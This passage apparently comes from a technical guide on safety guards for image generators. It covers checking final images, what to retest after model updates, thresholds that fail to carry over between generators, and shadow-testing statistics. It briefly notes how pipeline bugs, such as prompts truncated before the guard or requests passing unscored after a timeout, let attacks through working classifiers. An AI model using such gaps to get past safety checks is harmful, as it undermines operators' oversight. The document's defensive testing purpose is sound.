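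A public service should check every picture before releasing it, even if it also runs the earlier checks. This final check adds little computation, because a classifier of InGuard's size needs very little compared with the denoiser, and the service has to decode the picture for the user anyway. The earlier checks are still useful because they save computation on blocked requests and can stop an unsafe picture from being generated.

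### What to retest after an update

A change to one component can invalidate checks elsewhere in the pipeline, including some that appear to have nothing to do with it.

| What changed | What to refit or measure again |
|---|---|
| Text encoder, or the fixed text around the prompt | Prompt classifier, stored concept vectors, embedding edits and their thresholds |
| Denoiser | Embedding edits, checks during generation, and how often flagged prompts give unsafe pictures |
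| Decoder and its latent format | Classifier on the estimated latent |
| Number of steps or strength of guidance | The steps at which checks run, and their thresholds |
| The guard's own language model | Layer, probe, threshold and the weights that combine it with other checks |
| Second-stage classifier | Combining weights and final threshold |

Published results suggest that a guard's settings may not carry over from one generator to another. InGuard needs different refusal levels for different generators, and the best value of α for editing pornographic prompts is −0.03 on Qwen-Image-2512 and 0.06 on HunyuanImage-2.1, although both use Qwen2.5-VL-7B as a text encoder. Li and colleagues fit a new detector for every generator. Neither study tests what happens when a generator receives an update. Until someone measures how quickly these detectors go out of date, an operator should assume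 that every update requires a new test.

An update can also require a different threshold even if the guard is as accurate as before, because a more capable model can do more harm with the requests that get through. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model was better at cyberattacks. Anthropic also improved the safeguards enough that they caused fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch.

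The test should cover the whole pipeline, not only the classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues found that software bugs could let attacks through even when the classifiers worked. For example, another component might cut a prompt short before the guard receives it, or a request might continue without a score when a time limit expires.

The operator can then run the updated guard in shadow alongside the old one before switching. With 100,000 harmless requests and a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the guard should flag about 100, with a standard error of 10. This sample is large enough to tell 0.1% from 0.15%, but a service that handles several languages needs one this large for each language. Shadow traffic contains too few harmful requests to measure recall, so the operator also has to repeat the earlier audit against labelled pictures.
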